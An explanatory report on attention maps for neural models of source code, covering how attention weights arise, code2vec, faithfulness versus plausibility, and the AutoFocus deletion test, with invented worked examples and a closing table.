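# Attention maps of source code: showing which tokens a neural model relies on

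## What an attention map of a program is

An attention map of source code is a picture of a program in which the strength of each token's colour shows how much weight a neural network gave that token (a name, a bracket, an operator) when making a prediction. These networks are called code models, and they take source code as input or produce it. Many of them compute such weights as part of their ordinary arithmetic, so a map takes little extra work to draw. Researchers still disagree about what it is evidence of.

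Here is a short Java method, with an invented score beside each line:

```java
void f(int[] a) {                                   // 0.04
    for (int i = 0; i < a.length; i++)              // 0.08
        for (int j = 0; j + 1 < a.length - i; j++)  // 0.12
            if (a[j] > a[j + 1]) {                  // 0.31
                int t = a[j];                       // 0.15
                a[j] = a[j + 1];                    // 0.17
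                a[j + 1] = t;                       // 0.13
            }
}
```

Suppose a code model labels this method "bubble sort", and an editor shades the tokens in each line according to the line's attention score, with darker shades for higher scores. The comparison of two neighbouring elements is darkest, followed by the swap. A programmer recognises bubble sort by these same two steps, and so may assume that the model did too.

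The attention map alone does not support that. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) gave a very similar bubble sort to code2vec, a network that proposes names for Java methods, and it predicted `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. When they renamed the parameter from `array` to `ttypes`, which does not change what the method does, the prediction became `contains`, at 99.97%. Adding an unused declaration, `int introsorter = 0;`, to two other methods changed their predicted names from `reverseArray` and `indexOf` to `sort`, at 100%.

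Yefet and colleagues used the model's gradients to search for names that would mislead it, so these are worst cases. Random names often misled it too. Among methods that code2vec had named correctly, only 34% kept their label through a series of random renamings, compared with 6% under the gradient search. In the bubble sort, at least, the compare-and-swap alone was not enough to keep the label.

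### The tasks

Six tasks recur in research on attention maps of code.

- Algorithm classification. The model reads a program and decides which algorithm it implements. Bui, Yu and Jiang (2019), in *AutoFocus*, used ten sorting algorithms. Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, asked language models whether Java methods from open-source projects implement bubble sort, binary search or one of five other algorithms.
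- Method naming. The model sees a method's body and proposes its name. code2vec, which Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018), in *code2vec*, introduced, can tell apart three methods with nearly the same loop and call them `contains`, `get` and `indexOf`.
- Summarisation, a short description of what a piece of code does. The boundary with method naming is loose: Pradel and Paltenghi, in *Thinking Like a Developer*, count a method name such as `updateState` as a summary.
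- Repair. The input contains a bug and the output should be the corrected code. One of Pradel and Paltenghi's examples is a square-root routine whose loop compares `x` with the current approximation, when it should compare `x` with the approximation squared.
- Fault detection. The model judges whether a function contains a bug or a security hole, and sometimes where. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) describes how to get from attention to a relevance score for every token on every line.
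- Code generation, in which a language model writes a program from a description. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (2023) compares the attention of models and programmers on this task, with 12 different ways of calculating the models' side.

### Tokens, subtokens and the syntax tree

A compiler first splits a program's text into tokens according to the grammar of the language. The condition `a[j] > a[j + 1]` has eleven tokens: four names, one number, two operators and four square brackets. Adding extra spaces between them doesn't change the tokens.

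Language models split the text differently. Their tokenizers learn frequent character sequences from a large body of text, and the resulting pieces, called subtokens here, often don't follow the grammar. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of `.factorial`, which is split into `.factor` and `ial`. With a space after the dot, it becomes a dot and a whole word. The same could happen to `a.length in the method above`. The two spellings are equivalent to a compiler, but a model may treat them differently. Li and colleagues tested nine models, and the strongest, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, switched between a correct and an incorrect result in 6.09% of the cases where a harmless rewrite had changed the subtokens. The colour on a name in an attention map may therefore combine the numbers of several subtokens, one of which may include a stray dot.

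After the compiler has its tokens, a parser arranges them into an abstract syntax tree (AST), the tree of statements and expressions that make up the program. The `if` statement above becomes roughly this:

```
if
├── condition: >
│   ├── a[j]
│   └── a[j + 1]
└── block
    ├── int t = a[j]
    ├── a[j] = a[j + 1]
    └── a[j + 1] = t
```

The syntax tree omits braces and semicolons because its shape already shows the structure they mark. Some code models read the tree instead of the text. Their weights belong to nodes of the tree or, in code2vec, to paths from one leaf to another, so whoever draws the map has to assign those weights back to the text. In this report, an attention weight is a number that the network computes, and an attention score is the value a token, statement or line gets after someone combines the weights.

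### How attention weights arise

Inside the network every element, whether token, subtoken or node, is a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Attention averages these vectors in unequal shares. The network first computes a relevance value $r_i$ for each element, typically by multiplying the element's vector with another vector, number by number, and adding up the products. A function called softmax turns the relevance values into weights:

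$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. The output is the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i h_i$, where $h_i$ is the vector of element $i$. With three tokens from the sorting method, and with invented relevance values and vectors, the computation runs as follows:

| Token | $r$ | $e^r$ | Weight | Vector | Weight × vector |
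|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `>` | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0.2, 0) | (0.13, 0) |
| `t` | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.73) |
| `i` | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) | (0.09, 0.09) |
| Sum | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | (0.22, 0.82) |

A map drawn from these weights would shade `>` darkest, but most of the output vector comes from `t` because its vector is much longer. This is one of several reasons researchers dispute whether a high weight shows that the model relied on a token.

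The weights are also relative. Removing `>` raises the weight of `t` from 0.24 to 0.73, although the relevance value of `t` stays the same. Because the weights must sum to 1, individual weights tend to be smaller in a long program. Alon and colleagues draw the four paths that code2vec weighted most heavily in the method it named `contains`, with weights of 0.23, 0.14, 0.09 and 0.07. These add up to 0.53, so nearly half the weight is on paths the drawing omits.

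code2vec runs this computation once, to pool a whole program into a single vector. Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, repeat it in many parallel heads and successive layers, which leaves no single obvious map to draw. *TokenScope* (2026), a tool for inspecting what language models do with code, plots a separate heat map for each head.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

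*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of a good explanation that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects how the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

An attention map can look plausible to a programmer and still be completely unfaithful to what the model relies on. For example, a classifier of sorting algorithms might learn to recognize quicksort by the variable name `pivot`, because nearly every quicksort in its training collection has that name and no other program does. On a new quicksort, its attention map might shade the loop that moves small elements to one side. A programmer would find this plausible, since that loop is what makes the program a quicksort. But renaming `pivot` to `p` would change the label to "merge sort", while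 scrambling the loop and keeping the name would leave the label unchanged, so the map is unfaithful. A faithful map would shade only `pivot`, which the same programmer would find implausible.

Real models rely on names in this way. Compton, Frank and colleagues (2020) found that code2vec's over-reliance on variable names can make models built on it less accurate at identifying algorithms. *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (2023) reports that models misclassified safe functions as vulnerable when those functions were given variable names common in vulnerable ones. With the reverse swap, models missed real vulnerabilities.

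Larger language models seem less dependent on names. Neumüller and colleagues replaced the identifiers in their Java methods with random ones and repeated the test on three models from 2024. Recall, the share of true implementations that a model finds, fell from 92% to 88% for GPT-4o mini and from 90% to 85% for Mixtral 8x22B. They describe a similar loss for Llama 3.1 70B, but their table shows its recall rising from 80% to 84%. Precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are correct, rose for all three, by 5 to 17 points. They guess that this is because the models no longer gave false positives for methods with misleading names such as `sort`.

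Nobody can judge faithfulness by looking at a map. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation, so their approval can only measure plausibility. Showing that people work better with the maps does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model, and their results would improve, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model decides.

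One can treat a map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, and test it by deleting the dark tokens to see whether the output changes, or the pale ones to see whether it stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass such tests on every input, and would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input than sort methods into faithful and unfaithful. The tests have their own weaknesses. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about this problem, notes that they rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and it considers the validation of faithfulness an open problem.

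In practice, measuring either quality means comparing two lists of numbers. For faithfulness, one list holds the attention scores and the other holds the change in output after each deletion. For plausibility, the second list holds a measure of human attention, such as how long programmers looked at each token. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 (one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only how well the two lists agree on the order of the elements. For example, attention scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 paired with output changes of 1, 2 and 3 have a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of 0.93.

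### Why people want such maps

Much of the interest in attention maps comes from the worry that a model may give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021) describes an Android method that code2vec correctly names `onCreate`. A programmer could infer the name from the call to the parent class's method of the same name, or from the Android-specific calls around it. Rabin and colleagues deleted pieces of the method for as long as the prediction stayed the same, which left a nearly empty method containing one call, `s.onCreate()`. The reference to the parent class and everything specific to Android were gone, but code2vec still predicted the name with a score of 0.79. A faithful map would have exposed this shortcut without the deletions, but they found that code2vec's built-in attention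 matched the essential tokens only poorly.

Maps could also help developers debug wrong answers. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2022) tentatively traces one wrong prediction to the identifier `f`, which often appears in functions named `open` in the training data. A developer who knows this can change the training data.

Attention maps might also help people read code faster. Developers spend more than half their time understanding programs, according to work cited by Neumüller and colleagues. Bui and colleagues shade statements in a code editor so that readers can start with the important ones, but they had not yet tested this with programmers. This is the least demanding of the three uses, because a map that darkens the lines worth reading helps the reader even if the model took its label from a variable name. In that case, someone using the same map to debug the model would look at the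 wrong line.

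## Attention that pools a program into one vector

The simplest attention maps come from code models that use a single set of attention weights to merge a whole program into one vector. Researchers built most of these models between 2016 and 2020, and transformers have since taken over their tasks, but much of the early evidence for and against attention maps comes from them.

### The pooling step

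A pooling model starts with a vector $h_i$ for every element of the program. In the networks that Bui and colleagues used to classify sorting algorithms, the elements are nodes of the syntax tree. Programs differ in size, but the last part of the network needs an input of fixed size, so the network has to merge the vectors. It does this with the help of one more vector, $a$, which has as many numbers as each $h_i$. Training sets $a$ along with the rest of the network, and afterwards $a$ is the same for every program. The weights $\alpha_i$ and the program vector $y$ are

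$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(h_i \cdot a)}{\sum_j \exp(h_j \cdot a)}, \qquad y = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

This is a softmax average in which the relevance value of element $i$ is the dot product $h_i \cdot a$. The example below uses four nodes of the bubble sort method, with $a = (2, 1)$ and invented vectors of two numbers each (real ones often have a hundred or more). The sums use unrounded values.

| Node | $h_i$ | $h_i \cdot a$ | $\exp(h_i \cdot a)$ | $\alpha_i$ | $\alpha_i h_i$ |
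|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if` | (0.8, 0.4) | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.51 | (0.41, 0.20) |
| `=` in the swap | (0.2, 0.8) | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.23 | (0.05, 0.18) |
| `for` | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.19 | (0.09, 0) |
| `int` | (0.1, −0.2) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 | (0.01, −0.01) |
| Sum | | | 14.43 | 1.00 | (0.56, 0.38) |

The network computes the weights before it compares $y$ with any label, so the map is the same whether a programmer wants to know why the model chose "bubble sort" or why it rejected "selection sort".

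Max pooling, an older way to merge the vectors, takes the largest number that any node has in each position. For the four nodes above, this gives (0.8, 0.8), with the first number from `if` and the second from `=`. Bui and colleagues replaced max pooling with attention because, in their view, max pooling doesn't show which node contributes more to the result. This slightly overstates the problem, since anyone can look up which node supplied each number. But in a vector of a hundred numbers, those nodes would be scattered over the program, and listing them wouldn't show how much each position in the vector matters for the label. Attention gives every node one number, which an editor can display as a shade.

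### code2vec and its paths

code2vec pools paths instead of nodes. A path starts at one leaf of the syntax tree, climbs to an ancestor that it shares with another leaf, and descends to that leaf. Alon and colleagues call the path together with the tokens at its two ends a path context. In the statement `x = 7;`, one path context consists of `x`, the route from the name up to the assignment and down to the number, and `7`. The most heavily weighted path in the method that code2vec named `contains` runs from `elements` up to the loop, then down through the `if` statement to `true` in `return true`. Alon and colleagues point out that this one path captures the main functionality of the method: it goes through the elements, checks a condition for each and returns true if the condition holds.

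code2vec turns a path context into a vector by looking up three learned vectors, one for each end token and one for the route between them. It joins the three and compresses the result to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. It then pools the path vectors into one program vector, using one weight per path. It takes the dot product of the program vector with a learned vector for every method name in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

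A path's vector contains no information from the rest of the method, so the same path context has the same relevance value wherever it occurs. Alon and colleagues observe that the path from `Object` to `target` has a higher weight in `contains` than in a similar method named `indexOf`. This difference must come entirely from the other paths in the two methods, but a reader comparing the two maps could easily think that the parameter mattered more to the prediction for `contains`.

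The learned weights help code2vec predict names. Alon and colleagues tested several ways of merging the paths on about 414,000 Java methods. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall over the words in a name. For a method called `countLines`, the prediction `count` has full precision but misses one of the two words.

| How the model merges paths | F1 |
|---|---|
| One path only, in training and prediction | 38.5 |
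| Attention in training, top path only in prediction | 49.1 |
| Equal weights | 49.4 |
| Attention, one weight per path | 58.4 |
| Attention, a separate weight for each of the vector's numbers | 59.3 |

Attention gains nine points over equal weights, so the weights contain something useful about the task. However, the top path alone is a poor substitute for the whole set. The most accurate version in the table uses 128 weights per path and scores about one point of F1 higher than the version that became code2vec, which uses a single weight per path. Alon and colleagues preferred the single weight partly because it is easier to interpret and draw, and partly because the 128-weight version trained more slowly.

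A path's weight also doesn't show which part of the path produced it. When Alon and colleagues hid the tokens at both ends of every path, F1 fell from 58.4 to 12.3, but it fell only to 40.6 when they hid the routes and kept the tokens. A dark line from `elements` to `true` therefore doesn't establish that the model uses the loop and the condition, since the weight may come largely from the word `elements`.

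### From paths to coloured tokens

Itoh, Kubo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Generation of Visual Attention Map for Source Code*, proposed a way to convert path weights into colours on the text. They wanted to compare code2vec's weights with where a programmer looks, which required a value for every pixel of the screen.

They first add the weight of each path to every node on that path. Some nodes correspond to a visible token, such as the keyword `if` or the sign `>`. They place a Gaussian, a smooth bump, on each of these tokens. Its height is the node's total weight, and its width matches the token's size on the screen. The attention map is the sum of these bumps.

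Their main example is a Java program that reads a word and then counts how often it occurs in a text, stopping at the marker `END_OF_TEXT`. These tokens scored highest:

| Token | Score |
|---|---|
| `if` (the test for the end of the text) | 1.33 |
| `"END_OF_TEXT"` | 1.31 |
| `while` | 1.17 |
| `args` | 0.89 |
| `word` | 0.48 |

Itoh and colleagues say that the top tokens match their intuition about what is important. The rest of the list fits less well. It includes `args`, a parameter that every Java program of this kind must declare but that this one never uses. The top five also leave out the second `if`, which performs the program's main task of comparing each word with the one to count.

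The score of 1.33 can't be a share of the decision, because it exceeds 1. The path weights of a program sum to 1, but the conversion adds each path's full weight to every node on the path. A path with nine nodes adds its weight nine times, so the scores of all nodes together come to much more than 1. Even so, if each path counted once, a single node could score at most 1, even if it lay on every path. Scores of 1.33 and 1.31 mean that some weight went to the same token more than once, perhaps because several nodes belong to one token or because neighbouring bumps overlap. Itoh and colleagues don't explain how this happened.

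The conversion also gives higher scores to tokens high in the tree. Suppose a syntax tree has ten leaves, which makes 45 possible paths, and a `while` loop has one leaf in its condition and seven in its body. Of the 45 paths, 23 pass through the `while` node: 16 connect the loop with the two leaves outside it, and 7 connect the condition with the body. Each leaf is on only 9 paths. If all paths had equal weights, `while` would score 0.51 and every leaf 0.20, purely because of the tree's shape. This effect could explain some of the darkness of `if` and `while` in the example, but not that of `"END_OF_TEXT"`, which is a leaf.

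Adding the weight to every node has a deeper problem. code2vec looks up the whole route as one symbol, and Alon and colleagues note that it treats two routes differing in a single node as being as distinct as any other two. The network never has a vector for the `if` in the middle of a route, so the score of that `if` in the map comes from the conversion and doesn't correspond to any quantity inside code2vec.

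Itoh and colleagues then recorded the eye movements of one research student, who had a little experience with Java, while the student read the word-counting program. They compared the recording with the map using the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen gaze point lies on a darker spot of the map than a randomly chosen pixel where the student didn't look. A map unrelated to the gaze would score 0.5, and a perfect map would score 1. The map scored 0.85, which they call moderate consistency.

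This is weak support even for the map's plausibility. Readers look at text and the map colours text, so any map that shades the letters and leaves the background white should score well above 0.5. Itoh and colleagues cut off the outer parts of the screen to reduce this effect, but plenty of white space remains to the right of short lines. They don't report the score of a map that shades every token equally, which would have shown how much the attention weights added. The student also scanned the entire program without noticeable focus, whereas the map was dark in only a few places. Itoh and colleagues hoped that a high AUC would prove to be a sign of expertise, but they couldn't test that with a single novice and no expert. Larger studies have since compared the attention of models and programmers.

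### One row of weights for each output word

A model that writes a sentence about a program needs different parts of the program for different words. Encoder–decoder models therefore compute the weights anew for each word. The encoder turns the program into vectors $h_i$, and the decoder writes the summary one word at a time while keeping a vector $s_t$ that represents what it has written so far. In the simplest form of this attention, $s_t$ takes the place of the fixed vector $a$:

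$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(h_i \cdot s_t)}{\sum_j \exp(h_j \cdot s_t)}$$

The result is a table with one row per output word and one column per token, which researchers usually draw as a heat map. Each row sums to 1. To colour the source code with it, they have to pick one row or average the rows.

LeClair, Haque and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Code Summarization via a Graph Neural Network*, trained such a model on a collection of 2.1 million Java methods with comments. The model has two encoders, one for the text and one for the syntax tree, so every output word has two rows of weights. One example is the method `sendGuess`, which shows "Querying..." in a status bar and writes a guess to an output stream. The human summary is "sends a guess to the server", and the model wrote "sends a guess to the socket".

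For the first word, "sends", the weights on both the text and the tree are high on `send`, and those on the tree are also high on `status`. LeClair and colleagues think the model copies a word, or writes one very close to it, when the two sets of weights agree like this. For the last word, "socket", the weights on the text are again high on `send` and `guess`, while those on the tree peak at `querying`. They conclude that these three words together led the model to "socket".

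The heat maps narrow down where to look, and a single map for the whole summary would have hidden the shift from `send` to `querying`. But the explanation for "socket" is a guess, because LeClair and colleagues didn't remove `querying` from the method to see whether the model would write "server" or another word instead.

Interpretations of this kind are hard to disprove. In *COBOL2VEC*, Kulshrestha and Lele (2022) shaded three COBOL snippets according to their decoder's attention weights. In a snippet that begins with `MOVE`, the verb has a high weight, which they explain by saying that it tells the compiler what to do. In a snippet that begins with `CALL`, the verb has a low weight, and they explain that what the program calls and where it stores the result matter more. If high and low weights on the verb both confirm that attention works as it should, the maps can't count as evidence that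 it does.

### Weights that copy a token

In one kind of model, an attention weight does have a definite effect on the output. In *A Convolutional Attention Network for Extreme Summarization of Source Code*, Allamanis, Peng and Sutton (2016) built a network that writes a method's name piece by piece. They found that about 35% of the pieces in method names also occur in the method's body. Some of these pieces never appeared in the training data, so the model can't produce them from its vocabulary. They therefore gave the model a second set of weights for copying pieces from the body.

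At every step the network computes ordinary attention weights $\alpha_i$, which it uses to average the vectors of the input pieces and choose a word from the vocabulary. It also computes copy weights $\kappa_i$, which sum to 1, and a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much copying counts. The probability that the next piece of the name is the word $m$ is

$$P(m) = \lambda \sum_{i:\, c_i = m} \kappa_i + (1 - \lambda)\, P_{\text{vocab}}(m)$$

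where $c_i$ is the input piece at position $i$ and $P_{\text{vocab}}(m)$ is the probability from the vocabulary. The sum runs over every place where $m$ occurs in the body.

They show the computation for a method whose body is `this.useBrowserCache = useBrowserCache;` and whose name is `setUseBrowserCache`:

| Piece of the name | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|
| `set` | 0.012 |
| `use` | 0.974 |
| `browser` | 0.969 |
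| `cache` | 0.583 |
| end of the name | 0.066 |

The word `set` isn't in the body, so the model takes it from its vocabulary, and then it mostly copies. Suppose the two occurrences of `use` have copy weights of 0.5 and 0.4 (the paper shows them only as shading). Copying then contributes 0.974 × 0.9 = 0.88 to the probability of `use`. An ordinary attention weight doesn't allow this calculation, because the vector it multiplies goes through further arithmetic before it becomes a probability. In this sense, copy weights are faithful to the last step of the model as long as $\lambda$ is high. They don't show why the network put them where it did, because it computes them from a window of surrounding code, and any part of that window could be responsible.

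Allamanis and colleagues draw both sets of weights as shades, but on different scales. The ordinary weights are usually spread thinly over the method, so the researchers divide them by the largest one, which always appears at full strength. The copy weights are concentrated on a few pieces and appear unscaled. A dark ordinary weight could therefore be a much smaller number than an equally dark copy weight. Any map with rescaled colours has this problem, which readers can't detect without the numbers.

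### A node's vector contains its neighbours

In code2vec, each weight belongs to a definite path. But in the networks of Bui and colleagues and of LeClair and colleagues, the nodes exchange information, a step called message passing, before the network computes any weights. In each round of LeClair and colleagues' version, the network adds a node's vector to its neighbours' vectors, multiplies the sum by learned numbers, and uses the result as the node's new vector.

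If the bubble sort's `if` statement is treated as a separate tree, the node `>` has three neighbours: the `if` node above it and the two array elements below it. LeClair and colleagues got their best overall results with two rounds, after which the vector of `>` is a sum of eleven terms, ignoring the learned numbers. Four are the original vector of `>`, the `if` node and the two array elements supply two each, and the block containing the swap supplies one. If the pooling step then gives `>` a weight of 0.31, an editor will shade `>` dark, although seven of the eleven terms came from other nodes.

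LeClair and colleagues regard this mixing as a strength of their model. They describe the `send` node in the example above as a learned combination of `send` with its neighbours `name`, `status`, `bar` and `info`. Their model then passes the nodes through a recurrent layer, which carries information from earlier nodes to later ones. So `send` could be dark because of almost any node before it.

Bui and colleagues add up the weights within each statement before they compare them with the effect of deleting statements. This should reduce the problem, because part of the mixing happens inside a statement. Some mixing still crosses statement boundaries. In the small tree above, two rounds were enough to bring information about the swap into the comparison.

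### What the weight leaves out

As the earlier example with `>` and `t` showed, a long vector with a small weight can contribute more to the pooled vector than a short one with a large weight. The contribution also depends on the direction of $h_i$, which the weight $\alpha_i$ reflects only through the dot product with $a$.

For a model like code2vec, one can work out exactly what each element does to the prediction. The score of a label is the dot product of the program vector $y$ with the label's vector $u$, and since $y$ is a weighted sum, the score splits into one term per element:

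$$y \cdot u = \sum_i \alpha_i\, (h_i \cdot u)$$

A map shows only the first factor of each term. Suppose the network that pooled the four nodes at the start of this section knows two labels, with the invented vectors (−2, 4) for "bubble sort" and (1, −1) for "selection sort". The terms are then as follows, again with totals from unrounded values:

| Node | Weight | Term for "bubble sort" | Term for "selection sort" |
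|---|---|---|---|
| `if` | 0.51 | 0 | 0.20 |
| `=` in the swap | 0.23 | 0.64 | −0.14 |
| `for` | 0.19 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| `int` | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

Softmax turns the totals into a probability of 55% for "bubble sort". The `if` node has more than half of the weight, but it adds nothing to the total for "bubble sort" and raises the total for the other label. Deleting it, with the remaining vectors unchanged, would raise the probability of "bubble sort" to 70%. The assignment in the swap produces the correct answer, but a map would show it with less than half the weight of `if`.

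Suppose the vector of `for` changes from (0.5, 0) to (0.9, −0.8), which is more than twice as long and points in a different direction. Its dot product with $a$ is still 1, so all four weights and the map stay the same. But the `for` node now contributes −0.94 to "bubble sort" and 0.32 to "selection sort", and the prediction switches to "selection sort" with a probability of 68%.

Vector length matters in real networks too, although the best measurements come from English text. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT, a transformer, on 992 Wikipedia passages. It multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to. BERT places very large weights on the marker that separates two paragraphs, but the vectors there are short, so the marker adds little to the output. Commas and full stops also had large weights and small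 contributions. The Spearman correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the marker and −0.06 for ordinary words, so an ordinary word's weight barely predicted the length of its vector.

Pooling models of code may not behave the same way. BERT uses separate learned parameters to compute each weight and the vector it multiplies, so one can grow while the other shrinks. In the pooling formula both come from the same $h_i$, which makes it harder for them to cancel out. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector also wouldn't have corrected the map of the four nodes. The vector of `if` is slightly longer than that of `=`, so `if` would have stayed darkest.

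## AutoFocus: comparing attention scores with the effect of deleting statements

AutoFocus tests whether a pooling network's attention scores are faithful. It deletes a statement, runs the network on the remaining code, and records how much the probability of the correct label falls. Bui and colleagues presented the technique in a four-page paper in November 2019.

Deletion measures influence more directly than attention does, but it is slower. One run of the network gives the attention scores of all statements, while the deletion test on a program with 30 statements takes 31 runs. Bui and colleagues therefore ask whether attention scores can replace the deletion test.

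### The six steps

1. Take a network that classifies programs by their syntax trees or graphs, make attention its pooling layer, and train it on labelled programs.
2. Run the trained network on a test program $p$. Its output includes a confidence $c(p)$, the probability of the program's correct class. Adding up the attention weights of the nodes in each statement $s$ gives the statement's attention score $a(s)$.
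3. Delete statement $s$ and run the network on the remaining program $p'_s$, which gives a new confidence $c(p'_s)$. Do this for every statement.
4. Compute the difference between the old and new confidence for each statement.
5. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the attention scores and these differences, which gives one number per program.
6. Colour the statements in an editor according to their scores.

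Bui and colleagues describe the steps for two kinds of network. In a tree-based convolutional network (TBCNN), each node gathers information from its children. In a gated graph neural network (GGNN), nodes exchange messages along the edges of the syntax tree and along extra edges, such as those linking a variable to the place where the program last changed it. Bui and colleagues published correlations only for the GGNN.

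AutoFocus always measures confidence in the correct class, even when the network chose another. If the network labels a bubble sort "selection sort", AutoFocus measures how deleting each statement affects the probability of "bubble sort". The result shows which statements supported the right answer. To find out what led to the wrong one, a developer would have to measure the probability of "selection sort" instead.

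### Scores and colours for nested statements

Bui and colleagues say that a statement's score is the sum of the scores of its "children", which could mean only the nodes directly below it. Bui's doctoral thesis, *Novel Deep Learning Methods Combined with Static Analysis for Source Code Processing* (2020), describes AutoFocus again. There, the sum includes all descendants, so a loop's score includes the scores of everything inside it.

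This makes a large difference to the bubble sort method shown earlier. The table uses the same invented line scores and treats each loop header as part of its loop:

| Statement | Weight on its own line | Score with everything inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Outer `for` | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Inner `for` | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| `if` | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| `int t = a[j];` | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| `a[j] = a[j + 1];` | 0.17 | 0.17 |
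| `a[j + 1] = t;` | 0.13 | 0.13 |

AutoFocus colours each token according to the score of the innermost statement that contains it. The `t` in `int t = a[j];` is inside the declaration, the `if` and both loops, so it gets the declaration's score of 0.15. The tokens in the outer loop's header get 0.96, so the header would be the darkest code in the method, even though its own line has less weight than any other statement's.

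In the thesis, Bui also proposes a way around this, which is to split loops and `if` statements into a header and the statements in the body, and treat each as a separate piece. Bui planned to use this split in a search for the smallest set of statements whose deletion changes the label, but had not yet implemented the search.

AutoFocus colours the letters of the code in the Visual Studio Code editor, on a grey scale from white for a score of 0 to black for a score of 1. Code with a very low score therefore nearly disappears on a white background. The editor shows the program twice, with attention scores on the left and changes in confidence on the right. Bui and colleagues describe the two views as similar but slightly different.

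Readers may also misinterpret the shading of a variable name. In related experiments on algorithm classification, Bui gave tree and graph networks mostly the types of the nodes, such as "loop" or "assignment", and left out variable names. The AutoFocus network probably didn't receive them either, because its starting vectors come from a method that represents node types. If so, it couldn't have used the name `pivot` to recognise quicksort, even when the editor shades that name dark.

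### What a deletion removes

To delete a statement, AutoFocus removes its nodes from the tree or graph, along with their edges and any statements nested inside. Deleting the `if` in bubble sort also deletes the swap, and deleting the outer loop leaves an empty method. Some deletions leave code that doesn't compile. Without `int t = a[j];`, for example, the last line of the swap uses an undeclared variable. The network can still process the result because it only needs a tree or a graph.

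Nesting affects both the attention scores and the deletion effects that AutoFocus compares. If a statement's score includes everything inside it, an outer loop always scores at least as high as any statement in it. Deleting the loop also removes more code than deleting any one of those statements, and will often have a larger effect on the network's output. A program with several levels of nesting can therefore show a positive correlation between scores and deletion effects even if the attention weights are unrelated to what the network relies on.

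AutoFocus visits the statements in post-order, so it reaches inner statements before the ones that contain them. In bubble sort it starts with the three lines of the swap, then moves to the `if`, the inner loop and the outer loop. Bui and colleagues call the procedure greedy and say that it goes back one statement when a deletion leads to a wrong classification. It isn't clear how this fits with deleting each statement from the full program, as step 3 requires.

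### The evaluation

Bui and colleagues tested AutoFocus on 1,023 Java programs from GitHub that implement ten sorting algorithms. They used about 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The graph network labelled 85% of the 200 test programs correctly. Across the test programs, the correlation between attention scores and confidence changes averaged 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.26.

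They call this a strong correlation and conclude that attention scores can help interpret what the network does. Their abstract mentions an evaluation on more than 1,000 programs, but they used most of those to train the network and calculated the correlations on the 200 test programs.

Bui collected and labeled programs by searching GitHub for files whose names or contents included the name of an algorithm, then discarded files of 500 bytes or less and removed near-duplicates. A check of 200 random results found an acceptable number of wrong files, but some labels may still be incorrect. In those cases, AutoFocus measures confidence in a label that doesn't fit the program.

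With 200 programs and a standard deviation of 0.26, the average correlation has a standard error of about 0.02, so it is clearly above zero in this test set. The correlations for individual programs vary much more. If they are spread roughly evenly around the mean, about two thirds fall between 0.39 and 0.91. A straight line through the attention scores accounts for 83% of the variation in the confidence changes at a correlation of 0.91, but only 15% at 0.39. However they are spread, a standard deviation this large means that at least one program had a correlation of 0.46 or lower, because no correlation can exceed 1.

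A programmer can't tell from one attention map which kind of program it shows. They could find out by deleting statements and measuring how the model's confidence changes, but then they wouldn't need the attention scores.

Some of the variation may be noise from short programs. For a program with ten statements, two unrelated lists of scores will have a correlation above 0.63 or below −0.63 about one time in twenty. Bui and colleagues don't report how many statements their programs have, so it's hard to tell how much of the variation is noise and how much comes from programs where attention is a poor guide.

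The correlation also doesn't measure how large the changes in confidence are. It could be 0.9 even if deleting any one statement lowered the network's confidence by less than 0.001, in which case no single statement would matter to the prediction. A histogram of the changes would have shown their size, but the paper's histogram shows only the correlations.

### Long statements get high scores

A statement's score is a sum, so it tends to grow with the number of nodes. Deleting a longer statement may also have a larger effect, simply because AutoFocus removes more of the program. Together, these tendencies could produce a high correlation even if the network spread its attention almost evenly.

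The following program is invented. It has five statements, none of them nested, which together contain all 65 of its nodes:

| Statement | Nodes | Attention score | Confidence drop | Score per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.013 |
| B | 7 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.014 |
| C | 9 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.017 |
| D | 20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| E | 25 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.016 |

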